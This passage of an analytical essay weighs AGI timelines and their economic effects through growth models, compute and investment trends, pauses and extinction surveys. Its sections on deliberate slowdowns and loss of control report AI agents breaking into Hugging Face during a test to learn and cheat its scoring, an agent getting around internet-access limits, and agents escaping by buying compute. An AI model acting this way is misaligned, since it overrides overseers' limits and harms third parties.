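Bottlenecks hold back output but can greatly raise the pay of the people who work in them. In the formula, human tasks earn a share of income equal to s × Y. With s at 10%, that share starts at 10% and approaches 100% as output approaches ten times its starting level, so the total pay for those tasks rises about a hundredfold. If machines later become able to do the remaining tasks, no worker can earn more than it costs to have a machine do the same job.

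This helps to explain why forecasts of wages under AGI differ so much. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024) studied transitions to AGI in which wages rise, stagnate or collapse, as Ruan (2026) notes in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*. In their model, AGI can fully replace human labour and investment can keep adding machines, but the supply of materials is fixed, so the machines eventually run short of materials unless technology improves. Output can therefore rise rapidly even after wages have collapsed, and owners of capital and materials would receive most of the gain.

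Korinek and colleagues' scenarios for 2030 show how wages could diverge earlier. In the most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and economic growth reaches 15% a year. Wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5% lower than they would be without AI, while other wages are 34% higher because electricians and builders become relatively scarce. Labour's share of national income falls from 60% to 45%. The scenarios have no probabilities attached, and the study's publisher, the Anthropic Institute, belongs to an AI company. The study does show that growth can temporarily rise fivefold or more even with an elasticity of 0.5 and people still doing all the physical work.

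### Energy, land, experiments and regulation

Other scarce inputs, such as land and energy, could limit growth even if machines did every task. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the sunlight reaching Earth carries about a thousand times the energy the world uses, and that towns and buildings cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. If output needed energy and land in fixed proportion, it could grow more than sixtyfold before land ran out, which would take 16 years at 30% a year. So land and energy would eventually end explosive growth but would not prevent it from starting.

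It is harder to say how quickly people could build the power stations, mines and factories. China has kept up growth of about 10% a year for decades, and briefly reached 15%, by adopting technology that already existed. Erdil and Besiroglu think it plausible that this 15% could double if AI helps with the construction. But China imported equipment from richer countries, which a whole world growing at 30% could not do, so the precedent is weaker than it looks.

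In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) object that explosive growth could be catastrophic for the environment. They expect efficiency gains to lead people to produce and consume more, which would cancel much of the saving. Pollution and habitat loss could become intolerable long before growth used up the available solar energy. Whether such damage would stop growth depends on politics, and O'Neill and colleagues want governments to cap resource use.

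Research also has physical limits. A drug trial takes time however clever the researcher is, and Korinek and colleagues find that AI speeds up innovation only slightly by 2030 because physical tasks hold research back. They call this estimate a likely lower bound, since their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. Slow experiments would weaken the acceleration that comes from new ideas, but they would do less to stop the initial jump, which in Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation comes from building more machine workers with existing technology.

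Erdil and Besiroglu expect regulation to be more like the control of nuclear weapons, which has been imperfect, than like the restrictions on nuclear power. From the 1780s to the 1840s England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers moved both abroad anyway. Davidson adds that one country without such restrictions might be enough for explosive growth. If a country with 5% of world output grew by 30% a year and the others by 3%, it would overtake the others combined in about 13 years.

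These replies work better against bans on AI than against rules that reserve certain jobs for people. At an elasticity of 0.5, a law that kept 5% of tasks human would limit output to 20 times its starting level, or 400 times if displaced workers moved into those jobs. Demand for human company could have the same effect. Erdil and Besiroglu think people would insist on human labour for 5% to 10% of today's tasks. That may be too low. Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected care and service jobs to make up more than half of the labour force by 2050 if AI progress is rapid, although machines could eventually take many of those jobs.

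### Model results and AGI in 2055

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma 2025), a RAND study, ran 1,000 simulations of an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI only assists people. In "Agent World", it can replace them and make copies of itself. The study's best-known result is that the economy grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster in Agent World than in Tool World. This figure does not measure the gain over an economy without AI.

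| Sytsma's scenario | Average growth, 2025 to 2045 | Median growth |
|---|---|---|
| No new AI | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% |

On average, the Agent World economy is about 3.6 times as large as the Tool World one by 2045, but the median growth rates imply a ratio of only about 1.7, because a few simulations with enormous growth pull up the average. The simulations also rest on assumptions that favour growth, namely that AI agents can replace workers perfectly, safety problems are solved, and the transition causes no disruption. Even so, growth in the typical simulation stays far below 30% a year, because it takes time to build enough computing power for agents to outnumber people. Growth becomes explosive only in simulations where AI agents make up more than 90% of researchers by the 2040s.

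Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, includes bottlenecks from tasks that depend on one another and from inputs that investment cannot increase. But it uses a single fixed number for how well AI can substitute for human tasks, and it leaves out laws that would keep certain occupations human. The growth it projects therefore depends heavily on that number. To model AGI arriving in 2055, a user would have to choose a value for an economy three decades away, in which firms had already reorganised around weaker AI.

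The next table shows the other results adjusted to assume that AGI arrives in 2055. The adjustment is rough, since none of the researchers made a forecast for that date.

| Basis | Output in 2075 (2055 = 1) |
|---|---|
| Sytsma, Tool World | 1.5 |
| Sytsma, Agent World (median) | 2.5 |
| Bottleneck formula, 10% human tasks, elasticity 0.5 | At most 10, or 100 if workers move |
| Growth of 30% a year from 2055 | 190 |

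Jones and Tonetti's 75-year delay would put explosive growth after 2075. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, moved to 2055, would within about four years make the economy 32% larger than it would be without AI. They did not extend the scenario further because robots could change the outcome.

If AGI arrived later, growth would probably accelerate more sharply. Chips and robots would be cheaper, so firms could build machine workers quickly once the software existed. Weaker AI would also have automated much of the easier work by then, and automating the last remaining tasks adds most to growth. But people would have had three decades to pass laws that protect particular jobs.

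### Nordhaus's tests and the data to watch

In 2021, the Nobel laureate economist William Nordhaus published tests of whether economic data show that a sharp acceleration in growth is approaching. If computing can easily replace other inputs, its share of the economy should rise as it gets cheaper, and growth should speed up. Davidson reports that Nordhaus found no such signs. Sytsma summarises the work as showing that an acceleration is not imminent but remains possible in the longer term. Davidson accepts the result as a reason to doubt explosive growth before about 2040, but it provides little evidence about the years from 2050 to 2075.

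Korinek and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that AI's effects on the labour market still looked small in national statistics, although its use had grown rapidly. They point out that the effects could stay small, or that this could be the beginning of a much more extreme future. Sales of AI chips are growing very fast, but the industry is still too small a part of the economy to affect overall growth much.

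Spending on automated work would be more informative. In the bottleneck formula with 10% human tasks, automated tasks fall from 90% of the economy's income to 8% once machines are a hundred times as productive, because people spend their money on what is still scarce. Economists could track spending on work that AI has made much cheaper, such as translation or programming. If its share of total spending shrinks, the elasticity is below 1 and Jones's weak links limit output. If demand grows enough to keep the share steady or raise it, the ceiling may be very high or nonexistent. Data from a few industries would not settle the question for the whole economy, but they will be available long before AGI.

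Wages for work that machines cannot yet do would help show how many bottlenecks remain. A steep rise in the pay of electricians and nurses relative to programmers would support the weak-link view, at least until robots could do those jobs. If pay in those jobs then fell towards the cost of running a robot while output kept growing, the bottleneck would be disappearing.

Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation depends most on the price of a robot that can do general physical work. It gives 30% growth only if the robot and its computer together cost no more than about $15,000. Even then, the world would have to expand its factories and power supply by about 30% a year. If one large country did this for a few years, it would show that construction is not the limit.

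## Whether exponential progress continues

Forecasters who expect AGI in the 2030s mostly assume that computing power and algorithms will keep improving about as fast as they have since 2020, while those who expect it around 2050 or later mostly assume a slowdown. The OECD's scenarios for 2030 range from a plateau in AI progress, like the one in airliner speeds after 1960, to AI that matches people at cognitive work. Bengio and colleagues report that the OECD considers all of these scenarios plausible.

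Even if nobody deliberately slows or halts AI development, some of its inputs are growing too fast for that growth to continue for decades.

### What grows, and how fast

The computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026). Most of that growth came from higher spending. Training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 each year and chip performance per dollar by about 1.5, which multiply to a little over five.

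Longer training runs have also contributed to the growth in training compute. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* finds that runs have grown longer by a factor of about 1.4 a year and are unlikely to last much more than a year. If runs stopped lengthening, fivefold annual growth in compute would fall to about 3.6-fold.

| Input | Recent growth per year | Main limit |
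|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training runs | 3.5 times | Investors' money, and eventually world output |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.5 times | Chip design and manufacturing |
| New AI computing capacity sold | 2.5 times | Chip factories |
| Power capacity of OpenAI's data centres | 3 times | Power stations and grid connections |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2 to 6 times | New ideas, and computing power to test them |

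The range for algorithms comes from Bengio and colleagues, who report a central estimate of threefold improvement a year. Genewein and colleagues cite a newer estimate of about sixfold. If computing power grows fivefold a year, effective compute grows tenfold a year when algorithms improve twofold, and 30-fold when they improve sixfold. A billionfold increase would take nine years at the slower rate and about six at the faster one. So as long as hardware keeps growing quickly, even a large error about algorithms moves the date by only a few years.

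### Spending and the size of the world economy

AI investment is already large. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts this year's capital spending by the biggest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that total capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. The cloud companies' spending has been growing by about 70% a year. If all AI investment kept growing at that rate and the world economy grew by 3%, AI's share of world output would be:

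- 2026: 0.9%
- 2028: 2.5%
- 2030: 7%
- 2032: 18%
- 2034: 50%
- 2036: more than 100%

Faster economic growth would only postpone the limit on investment. Even if world output grew by 30% a year from now on, investment growing by 70% a year would overtake it around 2044. Growth in spending would have to slow to the pace of the economy long before then, after which computing power would grow mainly because chips got better.

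The leading companies may reach a nearer limit. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15% to 20% of the computing power of the world's working AI chips. OpenAI had been quadrupling its computing power each year, while the world total tripled in 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, if two companies started with 20% and both growth rates continued, they would hold about 80% within five years. They could then grow only about as fast as the world's supply of chips. For that supply to grow fourfold a year, investment would have to more than double every year.

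So far, investors have been willing to pay. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its yearly revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders have since committed nearly $50 billion to it. Most of that money buys Google-designed chips, and their supplier, Broadcom, has promised to cover much of the loss if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders provided $4.5 billion in chip financing without that promise, at 8.5% interest. The companies behind the deal want to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing the same way by 2028.

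Finance therefore looks unlikely to cause a slowdown in the next year or two, but this is less certain further out. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending at five large cloud companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Growth in spending would then depend more on borrowing, which lets companies spend earlier but does not change how much the world produces.

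### Chips, electricity and text

Larger projects also take longer to build. A company can rent a small number of chips almost at once, but a data centre takes one or two years to build, and a new advanced chip factory takes four or five. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors will want to see returns from one stage before they pay for the next, so longer waits will slow the growth of computing power. It estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to the wait. If the 2025 trend continued, a company would own a trillion dollars' worth of computing equipment around 2030, but the longer waits would delay this until about 2035.

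This limit had not taken effect by late 2026. The estimate used growth of 2.2 times a year in OpenAI's computing stock, but OpenAI's president has since testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. Anthropic's spending has been growing even faster, at four times a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Anthropic's lenders also committed much of their money before its revenue surged, rather than waiting for returns as the argument assumes. A shortage of chip factories is harder to avoid, because more money cannot produce a finished factory by next year.

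Electricity probably won't stop growth before 2030 either. Bengio and colleagues expect the largest training runs to need 4 to 16 gigawatts by then, and think American construction plans can support runs of around 10 gigawatts. But OpenAI's data-centre capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. If it kept tripling each year, it would reach about 460 gigawatts by the end of 2030, roughly the average electricity use of the United States. OpenAI expects somewhat slower growth, to a little over 10 gigawatts in 2027.

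Text may run short sooner. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words and would grow 50% by 2030. Much of this text is of little use for training. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov (2025) calculates that an efficient training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which he thinks possible around 2028, would ideally use 1,400 trillion tokens. Recent models with disclosed figures used 36 to 40 trillion. Developers can repeat text about five times with little loss, and up to 15 times with some benefit, but they would still have fewer tokens than such a run would ideally use.

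AI systems can generate more training data themselves, especially in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Answers in strategy or creative writing are harder to check, and errors may build up from one generation of models to the next. A shortage of text could therefore barely affect progress in programming but slow it in other kinds of work that AGI has to cover.

### Ord's argument for a slowdown after 2027

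Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, expects progress to slow even if companies can still buy more chips, because he thinks each further improvement needs a much larger increase in computing power than the last.

Companies can use extra computing power in three ways. They can train a model on more text (pre-training), let it practise tasks and reward success (reinforcement learning), or let it think for longer each time someone uses it (inference). Ord expects all three to become less rewarding:

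1. In pre-training, a developer has to double computing power 20 times, a millionfold increase, to halve a standard measure of a model's error. Good text is also running out.
2. Reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times as much computing power to match the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference, as Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimates from OpenAI's benchmark results. It produced large gains recently because companies had started with so little of it.
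3. Longer thinking does work, but the company has to pay for it every time a customer asks a question.

In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord guesses that companies could still scale up reinforcement learning tenfold, and then perhaps tenfold again. By his estimate, that hundredfold increase would help only as much as a tenfold increase in inference. He concludes that computing power's contribution to AI progress will roughly halve, and predicts "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He accepts that researchers may find a new way to turn computing power into ability, as chipmakers repeatedly found new ways to continue Moore's law.

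Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast, and that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales. Genewein and colleagues cite studies in which the price of a fixed benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 13 each year. At that rate, an answer that costs too much today may be affordable in a year or two. This is a good reply to the worry about lasting costs, but a weaker one about the frontier, because some of the most capable systems will always be too new to have become cheap.

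The evidence from 2026 can't settle the dispute, since Ord expected the slowdown to start later. Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities has kept rising at a steady pace. Demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than supply, which supports Ord's concern about the cost of inference. But Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold, so companies are evidently getting more work out of each chip.

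### What slower computing growth would do to AI progress

Nesov estimates how fast computing power would grow if investors stopped increasing their budgets. The computing power of the largest training systems was growing about 3.55-fold a year, and their cost 2.35-fold. At that rate, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. He doubts that anyone would pay $770 billion unless AI had become far more valuable by then. With a fixed budget, computing power would grow only as fast as chips improve, about 1.4-fold a year. The 2,000-fold increase that he projects from 2022 to 2028 would then take another 22 years to repeat, until 2050.

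The date depends on how high spending rises and how quickly chips improve afterwards. If the final budget were ten times larger, the second 2,000-fold increase would finish about seven years earlier. One commenter on Nesov's post, who looked at chip production instead of budgets, expected growth of about 1.56 times a year, which would bring the date forward to about 2045.

Slower hardware growth could also slow down algorithms, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model that includes both effects. It reduces to:

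growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of computing power

Here the growth rates are measured in doublings per year, and c is a constant estimated from OpenAI's history. If computing power doubles half as often, the time horizon does too. Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's 2025 spending forecast, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under that forecast, AI would reach month-long tasks at a 50% success rate in 2033 instead of 2029, and at an 80% success rate seven years later than if the trend continued.

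A slowdown most delays the goals that are furthest away when it begins. Suppose annual growth in computing power fell from a factor of 5 to a factor of 1.4 at the start of 2030. If growth in AI's time horizon (the length of tasks it can complete) slowed in proportion, the horizon would double every 33 months instead of every seven. Starting from METR's figure of 16 hours in May 2026, AI would reach tasks that take a working year in late 2031 instead of mid-2030, and tasks as long as a 40-year career in about 2046 instead of 2033.

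Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two families of language models, each with similar algorithms but different amounts of training. Time horizons rose with computing power at similar rates in both families, though the gains flattened somewhat for the largest models. The researchers do not consider this evidence decisive. A bigger problem for the model is that time horizons have grown faster since 2024. Epoch AI's estimate shows no matching acceleration in training computation, although companies have disclosed little about their newest models. If time horizons can grow faster without faster growth in computing power, a hardware slowdown may also slow them less than the model predicts.

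The model also assumes that extra research labour, human or artificial, cannot make up for a shortage of computing power. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, argues against this, giving a good chance that AI could keep speeding up work on algorithms without more hardware. Forecasters in a pilot study cited by Bengio and colleagues were more doubtful. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median chance of 20% that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two, and superforecasters gave 8%.

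### An illustrative calculation

The next figures are illustrative. They show how a slowdown can turn an early date into a mid-century one.

Suppose effective compute grows 15-fold a year until 2030, five times from computing power and three times from algorithms. That is about 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, or 4.7 in the four years from 2026. From 2030 it grows only 2.1-fold a year, or 0.32 orders of magnitude, because chips improve 1.4 times a year and algorithms 1.5 times. If AGI needs N orders of magnitude more effective compute than the largest systems of 2026 had, and N is above 4.7, it arrives in the year

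2030 + (N − 4.7) / 0.32

The table also includes other assumptions about growth after 2030.

| Yearly growth after 2030 | N = 9 | N = 12 | N = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 times: no slowdown | 2034 | 2036 | 2039 |
| 6.7 times: computing power contributes half as much | 2035 | 2039 | 2042 |
| 4.2 times: budgets stop rising, algorithms keep their pace | 2037 | 2042 | 2047 |
| 2.1 times: algorithms slow down too | 2043 | 2053 | 2062 |
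| 1.8 times: algorithms slow as much as computing power | 2047 | 2060 | 2072 |

The second row is a literal reading of Ord's view that the contribution from computing power will halve. On its own, that delays AGI by only one to four years. With these requirements, AGI arrives as late as mid-century only if progress in algorithms also slows. The rate of algorithmic progress, which made little difference while hardware was growing quickly, now changes the date by up to 25 years.

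Nobody knows what N is. It could be smaller than nine, but if AGI needs an idea that current methods lack, no amount of computing power would be enough without it. Cotra's biological anchors give a rough sense of scale. If effective compute has grown since GPT-3 at the rate Crox measured, even her evolution anchor is only about 11 orders of magnitude above the largest systems of 2026, so an N of 15 is very high by that standard.

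With steady 15-fold growth, effective compute would rise by about 28 orders of magnitude by 2050. Anyone who expects both that growth and AGI after 2050 must think that AGI needs vastly more compute than the evolution anchor, or something that compute and gradual improvements in algorithms cannot supply. This helps explain why the compute-based models that Sarma and colleagues reviewed centre on the 2030s. Forecasters who give a mid-century date are usually assuming slower growth, even if they don't say so. In the 2.1-fold case, AGI arrives between 2050 and 2075 if N is between about 11 and 19.

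A slowdown would also change how likely AGI is to arrive in any given year. Someone who considered every value of N in a wide range equally likely would give each year before 2030 almost four times the chance of each later year.

### Signs of a slowdown by 2030

A slowdown would probably appear first in sales of AI chips. The computing capacity sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further, but the change is not statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between generations of chips. Growth of about 1.5-fold a year would mean that spending had stopped rising, because better chips alone would produce that much growth.

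The computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. In November 2026 the largest had capacity equivalent to 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If nothing larger opens by then, the doubling time will have lengthened to about 11 months.

The size of training runs would be the most direct evidence. According to Epoch AI, the largest known run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Fivefold annual growth would bring the record to about 1.6 × 10³⁰ in 2030, while Nesov's slowdown would leave it near 10²⁹. Developers may not publish the figures, but a 16-fold difference should be large enough to detect from the chips and electricity they use.

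A slowdown would take longer to show in AI's abilities. Another commenter on Nesov's post expected that if growth in computing power fell sharply by 2029, progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, because companies would still be learning to use what they had already bought. Rapid progress in 2030 would therefore not prove that AI can keep improving without more hardware. If rapid progress continued until about 2033, after chip sales had flattened, the hardware slowdown would no longer be a good reason to expect AGI around mid-century. On Ord's view, spending would instead keep rising while abilities improved more slowly. On Epoch AI's index, progress might fall from 14 points a year towards six, the rate for models without the recent reasoning methods.

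## Whether catastrophe, loss of control or a deliberate halt intervenes

The most quoted survey dates for AGI rest on the assumption that nothing goes badly wrong first. A war, a disaster, or a decision by governments or companies to slow down could delay AGI. Losing control of AI might not delay AGI, but it could take away the benefits predicted in growth forecasts.

### What the no-disruption assumption leaves out

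The dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in both Müller and Bostrom's survey and that of Grace and colleagues are conditional on science continuing "without major negative disruption". The 2011 conference survey used a narrower condition, "assuming no global catastrophe halts progress". A depression that halved research budgets would violate the first condition but probably not the 2011 one.

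It is unclear whether a treaty that stopped AI research would count as a disruption. A respondent who thought it would be good for humanity might not call it negative, and might already have allowed for it in their date. So nobody knows exactly which risks the published dates leave out. Grace and colleagues did not attach the condition to full automation of labor (FAOL), so their FAOL date of 2116 should allow for wars and treaties, while their HLMI date of 2047 does not.

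The formula for conditional forecasts shows how much this can matter. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2060 if nothing disrupts research. The forecaster puts the chance of a disruption at 20%, and thinks AGI would then have only a 20% chance of arriving by 2060. The overall chance is:

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 48% + 4% = 52%

The risk of disruption costs eight percentage points. It would have to exceed 25% to make arrival by 2060 less likely than not.

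A small loss of probability can still delay a median date by many years. If there is again a 20% chance of a disruption that cuts the chance of arrival to a third, the median in the 2023 HLMI forecast moves from 2047 to about 2064. The adjusted curve reaches 50% when the original reaches about 58%, and the original rises only from 51% in 2050 to 63% in 2075.

Forecasts for nearer dates are less exposed to disruption because there is less time for it to happen. A 20% chance of disruption by 2060, spread evenly, is about 0.7% a year, or 4% by 2032. The LEAP experts' 80% chance of AGI before 2100 should need no correction for disruption, since they gave it as an unconditional probability. Lowering it for wars or treaties would count them twice.

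### War and other outside shocks

Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a Chinese blockade or invasion could cut off most of the supply. Replacing the factories would take years.

In the earlier illustrative calculation, computing power grew fivefold a year and algorithms improved threefold. Suppose a war stopped the growth in computing power for five years. If algorithms kept improving at the old pace, AGI would arrive about three years late. If algorithms stalled too, it would arrive five years late. Such a war could delay AGI from 2045 to 2050, but not from 2032 to 2050. A wider war that destroyed data centres or ended private investment would delay AGI longer. But governments at war might also spend heavily on AI.

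The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed the LEAP panel in May and June 2026 about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years. If AI progress is rapid up to 2030, the median expert gives a 15% chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and a 10% chance of one caused by AI. That leaves roughly 5% for other causes, such as nuclear war or a natural pandemic, though subtracting one median from another is only approximate. The chance of a shock that delays AGI must be higher, because a war over Taiwan could delay it while killing far less than 10% of humanity.

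### Slowing down on purpose

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan depends on a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China. Companies in several countries would scale up slowly and publish everything except their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's six writers, argues that the delay would give society more time to prepare for superintelligence and solve the problems it brings.

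In the same month, employees of leading AI companies made a more modest request in a letter. They called for government support for an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace" automated AI development (Fortune, 2026). They wanted governments to have the option of slowing AI down.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development on 12 September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him. According to the news agency ANI, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies, coordinating the pace across the industry and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thought this was too little. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, he said companies exaggerate the coordination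 problem and could simply stop on their own.

Companies had by then paused some of their work. During a test in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Path to Astra* explains that in August OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until the 28th. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The Press Trust of India reported that in September OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access.

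Pauses of a few weeks hardly affect long-range dates. If the whole industry lost one month of every year, eight years of work would take about 8.7 years, and an early forecast of 2034 would become 2035.

The American government has rejected a slowdown. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a Treasury official: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." This is a good argument against stopping alone, but a weaker one against an agreement that would let each side verify that the other had slowed down too. The two governments can negotiate such an agreement only if both want one.

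Smaller restrictions look more likely. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts and superforecasters give a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. In June 2026 the American government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, but this did not count towards the forecast because the models had already been released. A ban on release would delay AGI under the institute's definition, which requires a product on sale, but not under that of Grace and colleagues, which requires only feasibility.

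AI researchers disagree about how fast AI should advance. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked them which global pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic. According to Portfolio, 34% chose faster, 29% the current pace and 34% slower. The share choosing "much slower" had risen from 5% to 9% in a year. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may have shifted after the incidents of 2026, but the surveys asked different questions, so the size of any shift is uncertain.

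### What a delay to 2050 would require

The same illustrative calculation can show how strict a treaty would have to be. The table assumes a treaty takes effect at the start of 2028. N is again the number of orders of magnitude effective compute must still grow by before AGI arrives.

| Policy from 2028 | N = 9 | N = 12 | N = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 2034 | 2036 | 2039 |
| Ten-year halt to all progress, then the old pace | 2044 | 2046 | 2049 |
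| Computing power frozen, algorithms improve 3 times a year | 2042 | 2048 | 2055 |
| Computing power frozen, algorithms improve 1.5 times a year | 2066 | 2083 | 2100 |

A limit on computing power alone may not delay AGI until 2050. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, AGI would still arrive before then in two of the three cases. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly without new hardware, but a treaty meant to last until 2050 might also have to restrict research. Research is much harder to police than data centres, because a few people can develop a new algorithm in private.

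Enforcement would also become harder each year. If algorithms became only 1.5 times as efficient each year, a system that took a million chips to train in 2028 would take about 300 of the same chips in 2048. Inspectors who at first watched a few dozen enormous sites would eventually have to watch ordinary office buildings.

To delay AGI until mid-century, the United States, China and any other country with enough chips to build it would have to enforce tight limits for more than 20 years. The AI Futures Project's proposal, one of the more ambitious, aims for a delay only until 2040. Someone who would expect AGI soon without regulation, but forecasts 2050 because of it, is therefore predicting far stricter rules than any government has proposed.

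A disaster could change what governments are willing to do. The median LEAP expert gives a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and superforecasters give 70%. Both groups think such an event, if it happens, is equally likely to come before or after 2035. Some panelists expect such disasters to lead to protective rules before anything much worse happens. If they are right, a halt is most likely in the worlds where AI advances fastest, so the earliest forecast dates would need the largest correction for the chance of a halt.

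### Losing control after AGI arrives

People would lose control of AI if it acted against their wishes and they could no longer correct it or turn it off. This could happen gradually. David Krueger, who runs the nonprofit Evitable, told the Los Angeles Times that people hand over more and more power as AI automates more of the economy (*Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). AI agents could also escape. Dean Ball of OpenAI describes agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks, Axios reports.

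The July attack on Hugging Face involved some of this behaviour on a small scale. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test scored them and how to cheat it. OpenAI moved to contain them when it discovered what they had done, so people did not lose control permanently. But its researchers did not know about the attack while it was happening, which matters more for the future than the damage did.

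A forecast of when AGI will arrive can be correct even if people later lose control of it. If AGI arrived in 2035 and people lost control of it in 2037, a survey respondent who had predicted 2035 would still have been right. The no-disruption assumption does not cover this risk, because it applies only to the time before AGI arrives. A forecast of economic growth to 2075, however, would fail completely, because it assumes that people are still there to produce and consume. Machines might go on building factories, but their output would no longer measure anyone's standard of living.

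### The chances that researchers give

Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and to divide 100% among five descriptions of its long-run effect on humanity. Respondents gave an average of 18% to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The average was 24% among attendees of the AGI conferences, 18% among the philosophers, 8% among the most-cited authors and 6% among the Greek researchers. Without the AGI conference attendees, the overall average would be about 12%.

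The AI Impacts surveys include a similar question and a more direct one about the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. In the latest round, from December 2024, the mean answer to the direct question was 18.3% and the median was 10%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

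| Survey | Event | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | HLMI's effect is extremely bad | – | 18% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | HLMI's effect is extremely bad | 5% | 9% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% | 18.3% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% | – |
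| LEAP experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% | – |

The AI Impacts question covers both extinction and disempowerment, in which people survive but permanently lose the ability to shape their future. A 2022 survey that Grace and colleagues cite covered only extinction from AI by 2100, and the median estimate was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

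Some people who work closely with advanced AI give much higher figures. The Los Angeles Times reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade above 10%. Irving puts the chance of extinction at about half. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes the safety researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. These people know the systems well, but those who already fear AI are more likely to take up safety work, so their views are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe.

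Self-selection can have a very large effect. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event answered a version of the AI Impacts question before the event began, and their average answer was 50.5%.

A common objection is that none of these numbers is a measured frequency, because nobody can count how many civilisations survived building AGI. Portfolio makes this point about the AI Impacts results. Geoffrey Hinton seems to accept it. According to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he told the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate it" and that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable.

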